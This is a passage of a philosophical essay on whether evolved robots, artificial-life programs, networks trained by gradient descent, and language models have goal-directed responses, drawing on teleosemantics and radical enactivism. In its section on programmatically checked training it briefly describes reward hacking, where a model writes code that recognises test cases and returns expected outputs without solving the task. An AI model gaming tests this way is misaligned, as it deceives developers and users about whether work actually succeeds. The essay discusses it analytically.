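Phil Husbands, who had worked on the Sussex robot, returned to these questions in 2025 in *Strange (mental) machines*, written with Rodriguez-Vergara and Rostowski. They ask how a simple organism could evaluate its own condition, as autopoietic enactivists say it does. If it evaluates one change in its structure by making another, the second change seems to need evaluating too, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism is enough, it isn't obvious why we should speak of a mind. Di Paolo's robots have such a mechanism,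 so monitoring can't distinguish them from a bacterium. Autopoietic enactivists have to rely on the fact that the bacterium's mechanism helps to maintain the system that produces it.

It is also unclear what exactly would have the basic mind, and radical enactivists can't dismiss this problem so easily. Froese and Ziemke point out that evolutionary algorithms need individuals to select among, and that a designer has to specify at least roughly what these are. At Sussex, 30 controllers took turns in one body, for perhaps three minutes each. Selection acted on the strings while the camera, motors and frame stayed the same. A string by itself doesn't approach anything, and the body had no selection history of this kind. The best candidate seems to be the whole robot while one controller is running it, but then the computer replaced the supposed owner of the mind every few minutes. In a frog,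 by contrast, the body and the controls evolved together and stay together for life. This difference doesn't prove that there was no mind at Sussex.

### Evolution without a score

Some researchers have tried to do without a scoring rule. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory, with occasional errors. His system, Tierra, divided processor time among the copies and deleted programs when the memory filled up, usually starting with the oldest. Programs that copied themselves quickly therefore became common, without anyone ranking them. The new programs included parasites of about 45 instructions, which were too short to contain their own copying code, so they searched the memory nearby for another program's and used that.

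Ray chose the conditions in which programs could survive, but he didn't ask for parasites or choose what the programs should do, so it is hard to argue that the parasites' behaviour served only his purpose. A parasite searched for copying code because its ancestors had reproduced by finding some, which makes the code a plausible target. Tierra also largely avoids the problem about simulated objects, because the copying code was really in the memory and the parasites really used it.

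Tierra may even suggest where larger individuals could come from. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues reconstruct radical enactivism as the view that parts which once lived separately came to depend on one another because this benefited them all. On this view, the responses of the whole eventually overrode those of the parts, and the whole became directed at things. The Sussex robot's camera and motors have no such history, but some of Tierra's programs could copy themselves only in groups, which is a small step in that direction.

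Tierra still doesn't meet Jonas's objection, because its programs, like the torpedo, don't need to act in order to exist. A program can be deleted, but until then it does nothing to maintain itself. If it stops running, its instructions stay unchanged in memory until the system removes them.

Other artificial-life models start from self-production instead. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell that keeps repairing breaks in its membrane with material it makes. The membrane breaks and is repaired more on the side facing away from a richer supply of raw material, so the cell drifts towards the supply. Froese and Ziemke consider this a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own, though they note that people disagree about whether a computer model of self-production could also be an instance of it.

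On a selection theory, however, the cell's drift has no target. The cell drifts because of the rules that Ikegami and Suzuki wrote, and no earlier cells survived or reproduced by moving this way. If such cells could divide and pass on differences in their membranes, those that found more material might leave more descendants, and the drift would then acquire a selection history. Each cell would also have to keep rebuilding itself, so Jonas's contrast with the torpedo would no longer count against it. The main remaining doubt would be whether a self-producing cell inside a computer really produces anything, which researchers could avoid by building the cells from chemicals.

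## Whether gradient-based training is a form of selection

Engineers nearly always train large neural networks by gradient descent rather than evolving them. Gradient descent starts with one network and changes its weights step by step to reduce its errors. As with the Sussex controllers, the weights end up as they are because of how the network performed, but there are no generations of competing networks. If such training isn't selection, a radical enactivist could accept that an evolved robot has a target but deny that an image classifier or a language model has one.

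### One weight, two methods

A simple network might have a single weight, w, and produce the output y = wx from an input x. Engineers want it to learn from one example, in which x is 1 and y should be 2. They measure its error by a number called the loss, here the square of the difference between the output and the correct answer. For this example the loss is (w − 2)², which is 0 when w is 2 and grows as w moves away from 2.

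The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, which in this case is 2(w − 2). When the gradient is negative, increasing w reduces the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, by the update rule

new w = w − (step size × gradient)

If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, one step goes as follows:

1. The network outputs 0, so the loss is 4.
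2. The gradient is 2(0 − 2), or −4.
3. The new weight is 0 − (0.1 × −4), or 0.4.
4. With this weight the loss is (0.4 − 2)², or 2.56.

The next step takes w to 0.72 and the loss to about 1.64. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.

Mutation and selection can solve the same problem. Starting again from w = 0, a computer makes two copies of the network with small random changes, one with w = 0.1 and one with w = −0.1. Their losses are 3.61 and 4.41, respectively. The computer keeps the first, deletes the second and repeats the process from there.

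Large networks learn by gradient descent in the same way, except that a procedure called backpropagation calculates a gradient for every weight. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes this process in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. AlexNet received a picture and assigned a probability to each of 1,000 labels. The training program compared these probabilities with the correct label, adjusted the weights to make that label more likely, and went on to the next picture.

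### What gradient descent lacks

The mutation method selected between two networks. Gradient descent had only one, so the weight 0.4 was never compared with an alternative. The computer also made no copies; it overwrote 0 with 0.4. The mutations were generated without regard to which direction would help, whereas gradient descent calculated the direction and size of the change before making it.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that mutations are random and that changes in training are not, but they think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics. Their conclusion seems right, because neither Millikan nor Garson requires variation to be random. If some chemical bias made useful mutations of the heart more common than harmful ones, hearts would still exist because they pumped blood. But Goldstein and Levinstein's own reason, that an optimisation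 process of either kind "creates a clear sense of a goal", is too broad. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl can be described as minimising its potential energy, but it doesn't have a goal.

Calculating the change in advance causes another problem, which they don't discuss. The weight 0.1 survived because of how a network with that weight had performed. Gradient descent put 0.4 in place before any network with that weight had produced an output, so the effects of 0.4 can't explain why it is there. In this respect, 0.4 is like a new mutation, which has no function at first. But a successful mutation then spreads, whereas 0.4 is replaced by 0.72 after one step.

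In AlexNet's supervised training, every example came with the right output, but nobody specified the values of the network's millions of weights. Supplying the right outputs can make training look more like instruction than selection. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, argues that many ordinary beliefs don't come from selection, because people acquire them by being told. Somebody who reads that Paris is the capital of France need not have considered and rejected any alternatives. The comparison applies to the label "panda", which AlexNet's training program supplied, but not to the weights. The one-weight example hides this difference, because there the correct output and the correct weight are the same number.

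### What training keeps

The case for treating training as selection starts with the fact that, when w reaches 2, the network gives the correct output, the gradient is 0 and the update rule leaves the weight unchanged. If something nudged w to 2.1, the next step would bring it back to 2.08. The network's output at each value therefore explains why the weight stays at 2 and why earlier values were replaced. Butlin says more generally that training preserves combinations of weights with the right effects and modifies those with the wrong ones. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that weight configurations which reduce error are more likely to survive, and that a configuration's function depends on its role in reducing the loss.

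The idea of survival fits what a network can do better than it fits the network's weights, because nearly every weight changes a little at nearly every step of training. AlexNet might, for example, come to respond to the dark patches around a panda's eyes. Later steps may alter all the weights involved, but they will tend to keep the response as long as it helps the network find the right label. Similarly, a reflex can last for years while the animal's cells replace their proteins. If training retains anything because of its effects, it is usually a response of this kind.

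### The same path by blind mutation

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied the simplest form of neuroevolution, the training of neural networks by mutation. A computer adds a small random number to every weight of one network, calculates the new loss, and either accepts the mutation or restores the old weights. They proved that as the mutations become smaller, this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added.

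Under a strict rule, the computer accepts a mutation only if the loss doesn't increase. Each mutation moves the weights partly along the gradient and partly at right angles to it. The sideways movements cancel out over many trials, but the movements along the gradient don't, because the computer rejects mutations that increase the loss. If σ is the typical size of the change to each weight, the weights move downhill by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per trial, however steep the gradient is. In the one-weight example, mutations of typical size 0.1 would raise w by an average of about 0.04 per trial. Under a more lenient rule, the computer also accepts some mutations that increase the loss, with probability e^(−βΔ), where Δ is the increase and β sets how strict the rule is. The average movement then matches ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

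Whitelam and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce a sine wave, using both neuroevolution and gradient descent. The largest network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Individual neuroevolution runs scattered around gradient descent's path, but averaging 100 runs gave almost exactly the network that gradient descent produced. When mutations were large enough, the two methods no longer matched. The proof also doesn't cover methods in which members of a population interact, so it doesn't apply to the competing controllers at Sussex.

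Even if small mutations can give a network's weights functions, gradient descent need not do so just because it reaches the same weights by the same path. Historical theories already distinguish between identical networks by how they arose, so they can also distinguish between identical paths by what caused each step. They should do so because simple gradient descent follows the same equation as a particle that a force pushes through a thick fluid, and if equal paths implied equal functions, the particle's position would have a function. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof that the paths match from a 1990s result about moving particles.

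The proof does show that blind variation makes little difference to the outcome when mutations are small, so anyone who thinks it makes a difference to function has to say why. This is difficult because some methods fall between keeping the better mutant and following the gradient. The mutants with weights of 0.1 and −0.1 had losses of 3.61 and 4.41. Dividing the difference between the losses by the difference between the weights gives −4, which is exactly the gradient at w = 0. A program could try both mutants, discard both, and use their scores to set w to 0.4. A strict theorist could deny that this is selection, because the program keeps nothing it has tested. But it differs from a program that keeps the better mutant only in how it uses the same scores, and it is hard to see why only one of these uses could help to make a response directed at something.

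### Functions without goals

Butlin holds that training gives networks functions but that only some kinds of training give them goals. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next, and Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but isn't an agent. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system acts, receives a reward, and then faces a situation that its own action helped to bring about. Butlin's main example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimated how much reward would follow from each action, and after acting it corrected its estimate in the direction of

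R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action DQN has just taken, R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ reduces the weight given to later rewards. Suppose DQN's estimate for a move was 4, the move scored nothing, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 9 − 4, or 5. The estimate for the move therefore rises even though the move earned nothing, which is how credit for a reward passes back to the moves that made it possible.

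Butlin concludes that such systems act for the sake of later results and so have goals. This is close to the sensorimotor coordination condition, which requires that a system's actions change what it senses next. DQN meets that condition within its game. AlexNet doesn't, so even if training gave its responses functions, it would not have a basic mind on any definition that includes the condition.

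Butlin also imagines engineers who record what a trained game player does in every situation and use supervised learning to make another network do the same. The imitator behaves identically, but Butlin denies that it has goals, because its training never took account of the later effects of its actions. An account based on copying might still credit it with goals. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, discusses Carolyn Price's example of a lion cub that learns to hunt by watching older lions. The cub gets no feedback while it watches, but it picks up techniques that caught prey. Likewise, the imitator makes its moves because the original player's moves earned points. A radical enactivist can hardly object that this history belongs to another system, since a frog's snap also gets its target from the snaps of other frogs.

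Language models first learn to predict the next word in existing text, and their predictions don't affect which text they see next. Butlin therefore denies that models with only this training have goals. But developers often then use reinforcement learning that rewards whole responses. Each word a model produces becomes part of its input for the next, so this later stage could meet Butlin's condition.

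### Weights, circuits and networks

A single weight is usually too small a part of a network to have much of a function of its own. Suppose a network adds two weights together, so that y = (u + v)x, and learns from the same example as before. If u starts at 0.6 and v at 0, gradient descent raises each by 0.7, to 1.3 and 0.7. If we swapped the starting values, the final values would be swapped too, and the network would do just as well. Training explains why the weights add up to 2, but each weight's share of that total depends on the starting values.

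A circuit, meaning a group of connected units that does part of a network's work, is a better candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it had developed a general method that places numbers on a circle and adds them there. The parts that had memorised answers then faded away. The training penalised large weights, so keeping both circuits carried an extra penalty, and the general circuit outlasted the memorising one because it could do the same work with smaller weights.

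This circuit plausibly has the function of adding. Goldstein and Levinstein's formula makes function depend on a role in reducing the loss, and it needs to specify that role this precisely. Every useful circuit helps reduce the loss, just as every useful organ contributes to fitness, but an organ's function is the particular contribution it makes.

The whole network matters most to radical enactivists if a basic mind's responses have to belong to a whole system. Kingsbury points out that a thing doesn't acquire a function merely because its parts have functions. A heap of spare clock parts has no function, even though each part does. But in training, the loss depends on the network's final output, so the feedback concerns what the whole network does, and we don't have to infer the network's function from the functions of its circuits. Ordinary training doesn't select the network over other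 networks. It changes responses within one network, as conditioning changes responses within one animal, and an animal's learned responses still belong to the animal.

### After training stops

Engineers usually freeze a network's weights once training ends. Butlin considers whether a frozen reinforcement learner is still an agent. It is not if agents must be able to learn in the right way, but it is if agents are systems that act as a result of such learning. Butlin prefers the second view, because whether an output is an action depends on what caused it. An etiological theorist can likewise say that functions depend on history, so a frozen network keeps any functions it gained in training. Similarly, a rat that had learned to press a lever for food, but could no longer learn, would still press it because pressing had brought food.

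Frozen weights are more of a problem for theories that require recent selection, because weights that don't change provide no variants for selection to eliminate. Memory error correction doesn't count as selection, since it restores useless weights as readily as useful ones. On the modern history view, a frozen network would eventually lose its functions, although it is unclear whether "recent" should be measured in years, uses or training steps. Schwartz's requirement of recent usefulness fits frozen networks better, but applying it would require a definition of usefulness for something that neither survives nor reproduces in the ordinary sense.

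Continued training can remove harmful changes. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, stresses that a network that learns a new task by gradient descent tends to lose its ability to do the old one. Engineers can prevent this by mixing old examples with the new. Training on the old examples then corrects any change that would damage the earlier ability, much as selection removes mutations that would damage a heart. Without the old examples, the ability degenerates far faster than an organ that selection no longer maintains, such as an emu's wings.

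A language model with frozen weights can also adapt during a conversation, using the examples and corrections in its input. Erden thinks "learning" is the wrong word for this, because the model's parameters don't change. But a model can retain a behavior without changing its parameters. Suppose a model tries three commands to open a file and only one works. The record of these attempts stays in its input, and the model keeps using the command that worked. While the record lasts, this behavior has a short history of being retained for its effects. Swampman's reaching would have a history no longer than this after he first succeeded in reaching for a cup.

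### Copying and retiring models

Developers can copy a trained network exactly. A company may test several versions of a model, deploy thousands of copies of the best one, and withdraw them when users prefer something newer. This is selection among whole networks. If a company deploys a new copy because earlier copies did something well, that copy seems to have a proper function by Millikan's definition, whether or not training gave it one.

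The function a model gets from deployment would be whatever led the company to make more copies of it, such as writing good code or pleasing users, and this might differ from what training rewarded. A model that learned to predict text could stay in service because people enjoy talking to it. Training and deployment could then give the same network conflicting functions. Evolution and learning can do the same to an animal that has learned to seek cocaine.

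Kingsbury distinguishes selection, which repeats a cycle of copying and variation, from sorting, which happens once. A company that picks the best of five models has mostly sorted them. The copies it makes of the chosen model are identical, so they add no variation, and its next model may start from new random weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have something more like a lineage. People train a popular model further in different ways and publish the results, and others build on the versions that work best. This repeats the cycle, although for far fewer generations than the evolution of frogs.

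People choose which models to copy, so this kind of selection faces the same objection about designers' purposes as artificial evolution. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a language model's purposes back through gradient descent to human beings, and through them to biological evolution. This gives the purposes a respectable history but makes them depend on minds that already existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a naturalistic theory of content has to rely on selection that is not intentional. A single gradient step meets this requirement more easily than a company's decision to retire a model, although people chose the loss function and the training examples.

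### What each account implies

On a strict copying account, gradient descent does not give weights functions of their own, because it alters a network that persists rather than copying it. Kingsbury suggests that a copy must at least share properties with the original, that the original must cause the copy to exist, and that some of the shared properties must depend on the original's having them. A network just after an update meets these conditions in relation to the network just before it. But a table today also meets them in relation to the same table yesterday, and Kingsbury says that the conditions are not sufficient.

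Trained weights could still have derived functions on Millikan's theory. A training program has the function of producing whatever weights reduce the loss, and the weights could derive a function from that one. But the program's function comes from the people who wrote it.

On Garson's account of differential retention, only some gradient-based training counts as selection, because the account requires rivals that affect one another's chances of being retained through a common resource. The successive values of a weight never exist together, and Garson denies that merely strengthening a connection gives it a new function, so the step from 0 to 0.4 doesn't create one. But the two circuits for modular addition existed in one network and competed to reduce the same error, so the one that lasted probably has a function. For most circuits in large networks, nobody knows whether there was ever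 a rival. Schwartz raised a similar problem about hearts.

Gradient descent fits most easily with accounts based on learning from feedback. Dretske requires an inner state to cause an output because the state correlates with something, and Butlin argues that AlexNet meets this requirement. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training links the pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because such intelligence has to come from learning. Shea also requires a system to produce its outcome across a range of inputs, which AlexNet does.

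Price and Kingsbury doubt that learning creates new functions even in animals, since evolution has already given learning mechanisms a function. Artiga replies that rats evolved to follow a rule, roughly to do whatever gets reinforced, and that following it means acquiring new functions. Levers and lights played no part in the evolution of rats, so only the rat's own history can explain why it should press a lever when a light is on. But a mouse that falls ill after eating blackberries contaminated by acid rain may learn to avoid its most nutritious food. It then does what its experience taught it, but its learning has failed to do what evolution favoured it for. Similarly, if somebody had typed 2 instead of 3 as the correct answer in the one-weight example, a weight of 2 would do what training kept it for but not what the engineers wanted. Functions that come from feedback are therefore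 not simply the engineers' intentions.

Since Hutto and Myin accept that learning can establish new norms, they would need a reason to accept this for a rat pressing a lever and deny it for DQN. The fact that a program calculates DQN's changes would not be enough. Butlin notes that researchers now use reinforcement learning algorithms to explain how animals learn the value of their actions, so the rat's brain may calculate its changes too.

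## What trained models would be directed at

Even if training, including gradient descent, gives functions to a network's responses, those responses still need targets. When a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", its response could be directed at the city, at the word, or at the approval of whoever reads the answer. A frog's snaps are directed at flies because earlier snaps had to reach flies for the snapping circuit to last. By the same reasoning, a model's target would be whatever its earlier responses had to reach in order for training to preserve them, which depends on where the feedback came from.

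Developers first train a chatbot to predict text (pre-training). They then adjust it using answers that people have written or rated and tasks whose results a program can check (post-training). Most philosophers who discuss this training ask what it leads a model's inner states to represent. We can adapt their arguments to basic minds by asking instead what the model's responses are directed at, and by replacing accuracy with success, though these philosophers don't do so themselves.

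### The next word

During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

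Only the text affects this number. If somebody wrote on a web page that the capital is Sydney, the same formula would make "Sydney" more likely. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, so any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, similarly argues that the activation vectors of pre-trained models, the lists of numbers they compute while processing text, represent how often words occur together.

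This conclusion needs a small change if basic minds have no content. The frog's circuit works because small dark moving things near frogs are usually flies, but the frog is directed at the flies, not the correlation. A language model likewise uses correlations between words to arrive at the next word. If a pre-trained model's responses have any target, that target should therefore be the next word in the text.

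Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that prediction can sometimes connect a model to more than words. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activations encoded whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. When they changed the activations so that a piece switched sides, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively conclude that these inner states have the function of carrying information about the board, and they limit this claim to restricted domains such as games. The first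 version of their paper (2023) relied instead on human ratings and on examples in a model's prompt.

The experiment matters because a correspondence between a network's activations and something in the world is not enough for representation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes this point, but argues that models trained only on text may still represent the world if such correspondences play the right role in them. In Othello-GPT, the correspondence does affect the output.

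Restated without appeal to content, the argument would be that Othello-GPT's predictions are directed at board positions, because training preserved them for fitting those positions. But the moves made so far in Othello completely determine the position, so the written record could supply all the information the network needed. Many of the games also came from a program that chose legal moves at random, and nobody had ever played them on a board.

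Removing content also weakens the argument because Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned with an inner state, whereas radical enactivists attribute directedness to a whole response. Activity in a frog's visual system corresponds to a fly's position, and the frog's tongue reaches that fly. In Othello-GPT, the inner state corresponds to the board, but the response produces a move. On a theory of content, the state can be about the board, but on a theory of directed responses, the response seems to be directed only at the next move.

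### What raters reward

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question, and developers train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the second network. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce the older method, and made this kind of research much more accessible.

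For one pair of answers, the loss in DPO is

−ln σ(β(a − b))

Here a is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer, b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both a and b start at 0, so the loss starts at about 0.69, and it falls as a increases relative to b.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who choose between answers only by how truthful they are. Training would then preserve inner states that helped the model give true answers. Because whether an answer is true depends on the world, they conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking facts. The model can still make mistakes, just as a frog can snap at a pellet. Restated without appeal to content, the claim would be that an answer about Canberra is directed at Canberra because earlier answers had to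 fit the city for judges to prefer them.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings. If all the judges wrongly believe that goldfish forget everything after a few seconds, they will prefer an answer that repeats this mistake, and training will make that answer more likely. Where judges are right, their beliefs coincide with the facts, much as flies coincide with small dark moving things in the frog's surroundings. Millikan separates such cases by asking which of the two produced the success. A judge's choice depends on what the judge believes, whether or not it is true, so the model's target seems to be the judge's approval.

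This is a good objection, but an intermediary doesn't always become the target. A truffle dog gets a biscuit when its handler sees a truffle, and a handler who can't tell truffles from similar fungi will sometimes reward the wrong find. Yet the dog's target is surely truffles rather than the handler's opinion, because the dog smells truffles and digs them up, so they play a direct part in its successes. A model can answer a question about goldfish without any contact with them. Goldfish affected the people who wrote about them, and those people's words affected the model. The case against a worldly target is therefore stronger if it depends on this lack of contact than on the role of the judges.

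Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should decide whether language models have intentionality, since it isn't what makes them so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a model performs and whether its states are about anything are separate questions. Radical enactivists should agree, since one successful reach for a cup might be enough to give Swampman's reaching a target.

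Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that models with identical weights can differ in what their states are about, much as the two identical can-collecting networks could differ in their targets. If a model trained only to predict text happened to have the same weights as one also trained on ratings, its states would lack the connections to the world that the ratings gave the other model's states.

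### Ancestry and contact

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, an article that came out in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, develops the point about contact. Cojocariu draws on Hutto and Myin's idea that a basic mind connects with the world without content, as when a cat tracks a mouse. Teleosemantics became convincing, on this view, because of animals whose own dealings with the world decided whether they survived. In a language model, three things that coincide in the frog come apart:

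1. The model learns from text, whereas frogs and their ancestors dealt with flies.
2. Its standards come from raters, who have dealt with the world themselves.
3. It succeeds by producing suitable language, not by coping with its surroundings.

Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from the raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly says that models trained only on language have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and ratings.

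Cojocariu grants that fires are among the distant causes of what a model says about fire, but distinguishes this causal history from contact with a fire. When a fly leaves a frog's view, the activity it was causing in the frog's eye stops. A model that reads "The kitchen is on fire" responds to the sentence whether or not there is a fire. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where going outside unprotected would kill them. The settlers would soon change how they talk to suit their new lives, but the model would keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trained it on their writing.

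The Mars example is less convincing than the distinction it is meant to illustrate. People have written a lot about Mars, so a current model that knew its users were there would be very unlikely to give this advice. Even if it failed to adjust, that wouldn't show that its responses had no target. A frog on Mars would still snap at pellets, and on a selection theory its target would still be flies.

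The distinction still holds, and it matters more once content is removed. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model, they suggest, is another link in this chain of testimony. But testimony passes on claims, which have content. Radical enactivists can therefore use it to explain how somebody who already takes part in the practice of making claims comes to think about uranium, but not how a basic mind gets a target, because a frog, for example, can't be told about flies. So the argument that best connects a language model to distant things doesn't work for ur-intentionality.

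A camera would give a model some contact with what is in front of it, and many current models can process images. But in a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such a model still needs the right learning history if its states are to be about more than patterns of pixels. For a radical enactivist, the success of the model's responses would have to depend partly on the things in the pictures.

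### Results that a program checks

Developers also train language models on tasks for which a program can check the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly in this way. Software ran the model's code on test cases and compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones. People chose the problems and wrote the tests, but training made answers that passed more likely whether or not anyone liked or believed them.

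Feedback from running code gives a model's responses a more plausible target than ratings do. When a model writes a program, runs it, receives an error message and corrects a line, its output changes its next input. The program exists in the computer's memory, as the copying code did in Tierra, and whether the response succeeds depends on how the program behaves. The target could therefore be a working program.

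The target could also be something less useful. A model may learn to write programs that recognise the test cases and return the expected results without solving the problem. If such programs passed during training, and the model writes them now for that reason, they succeed by the standard of its history, even though its developers would call this cheating. The target would be a program that passes the tests, just as the Sussex robot's target may have been a place on the wall instead of the triangle that hung there.

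It is harder to say which part of a system would have the target. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current systems often combine one or more language models with stored memories, search tools and programs they can run. They ask whether the content belongs to the base model, the whole assembly, one planning component or an extended loop of tool use. The same question arises for directedness, because training changed the model's weights but the whole loop produces the working program.

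*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids these problems by setting training history aside. On its account, a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, so a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it learned only to predict text. A component's function is its contribution to this use, whether or not anybody understands the component. The Romans didn't know that certain minerals made their concrete durable in seawater, but strengthening the concrete was still the minerals' function. This account may suit engineers who want to know why a model fails at its present job. But such functions can't give a model a basic mind, because they come from people's intentions, which already have content. A thing can also have a function of this kind without being directed at anything, as a hammer does when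 people use it to drive nails.

### Language without a basic mind

Language models pose a further problem for radical enactivism, but not for teleosemantics. Hutto and Myin hold that content comes from practices of making claims, and that only creatures with basic minds can join those practices. A language model learns from the text those practices have produced, but it began without a basic mind.

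In Cojocariu's account, a child first interacts with dogs, then hears the word "dog" while doing so. Later she learns to use the word with no dog around, as in "Dogs are mammals", and finally she can relate the two uses to each other. Cojocariu says that language models begin and remain at the stage of "Dogs are mammals", and that they can't go through the sequence in reverse. Models do reflect the difference between the two uses. In their internal spaces, sentences such as "The dog jumped onto the couch" cluster more tightly than general statements about dogs. Cojocariu takes this to be a trace of the speakers' experience. That seems plausible, but a defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept it too.

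Radical enactivists care that basic minds come before content because they want to explain where content comes from. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what determines the content of states in a system already organised to use content, and that it presupposes such a system when philosophers use it to explain how representation began. Hutto and Myin try to avoid this circularity by starting with basic minds. If a language model could acquire content without a basic mind, their starting point would look unnecessary.

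Radical enactivists can reply that a model's answers may be true or false without the model making any claims. An automatic announcement at a railway station is false if it gives the wrong platform, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker has made a mistake about trains. The words are part of a practice among people, who rely on them and complain when they are wrong. This explains how a chatbot's answer can be false even if the chatbot has neither content of its own nor a basic mind.

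Human beings acquired these abilities in one order, but another order may still be possible. To judge whether it is, we need to know what a basic mind contributes. When a parent tells a child that the cat is beside the mat and not on it, both of them can look at the cat, so the child can connect the correction with something besides the parent's words. A model that learns only from text gets the same correction but can't look at the cat. If this connection is what the model lacks, later training could perhaps supply it, and the order of learning wouldn't matter much.

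If the model's surroundings can consist of text, a radical enactivist might say that reinforcement learning on whole responses produces a basic mind directed at words. But it would be directed at them in the way a starling that imitates a telephone is directed at the sound, without necessarily taking the ringing to mean that somebody is calling. To treat "The cat is on the mat" as a claim, the model would need to deal with something that the sentence could be wrong about.

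### A robot that learns by trying

A robot controller can have what a language model lacks, even if it has no language. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a robot to collect soda cans. The robot has a camera, wheels and an arm, and it receives a reward whenever a sensor in its bin detects a can. After enough attempts, it drives up to cans, grips them and drops them in the bin.

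Cans played a direct part in the robot's training. They reflected light into the camera, resisted the gripper and set off the sensor. If somebody moves a can while the robot is approaching, the camera's signal changes and so does the robot's path. None of this depends on a rater's beliefs about cans or on text about them. On a selection theory that accepts learning from feedback, cans are therefore a good candidate for the robot's target. A badly chosen reward could still make the target less specific. If the sensor measured only weight and there were stones on the floor during training, the target might be anything heavy enough, but the robot finds and handles stones too.

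The robot would meet Cojocariu's demand for contact, though perhaps not the demand that its encounters matter to it. Cojocariu also argues that adding a camera isn't enough if a system learns from large batches of data in parallel, because animals encounter things one after another from a particular place. Engineers often train controllers on thousands of simulated robots at once. But the selection that shaped the frog's snap also took place in many frogs at the same time, so on a selection theory parallel training doesn't rule out a target. Simulation is a more serious problem, because a controller trained only on simulated cans has the same difficulty as Fitzpatrick's agents with simulated circles, though further training on real cans would remove it.

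Some robots combine the two kinds of training. In an older system called SayCan, a language model broke an instruction into steps and a separate controller carried them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the body added nothing to what the model's states were about. They contrast this with recent models that link vision, language and action, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these on images, words, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. Some inner states then persist because they help the robot choose actions that produce a certain result.

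On an account without content, a robot's reach for a cup could be directed at the cup because earlier reaches of that kind grasped one. If the robot was trained to imitate recorded movements, those successes may have been a human operator's, as they were the older lions' in Price's example of the cub. These robots also reverse the human order of learning, because they usually start from a model that has already learned from text. Once such a robot can handle a cup, a person can say "No, the other cup" while both of them are dealing with the same two cups. This is much closer to the case of the parent and child than anything in text-only training. The words are then connected to objects that the robot and the person can both act on, though this doesn't show that the robot makes claims.

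### The case against agency

Other enactivists would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they deny that language models are agents. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must produce itself as an individual through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its environment. They argue that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. They say a chatbot is more like a "library-that-talks", which can hold a real conversation with a person without having purposes of its own.

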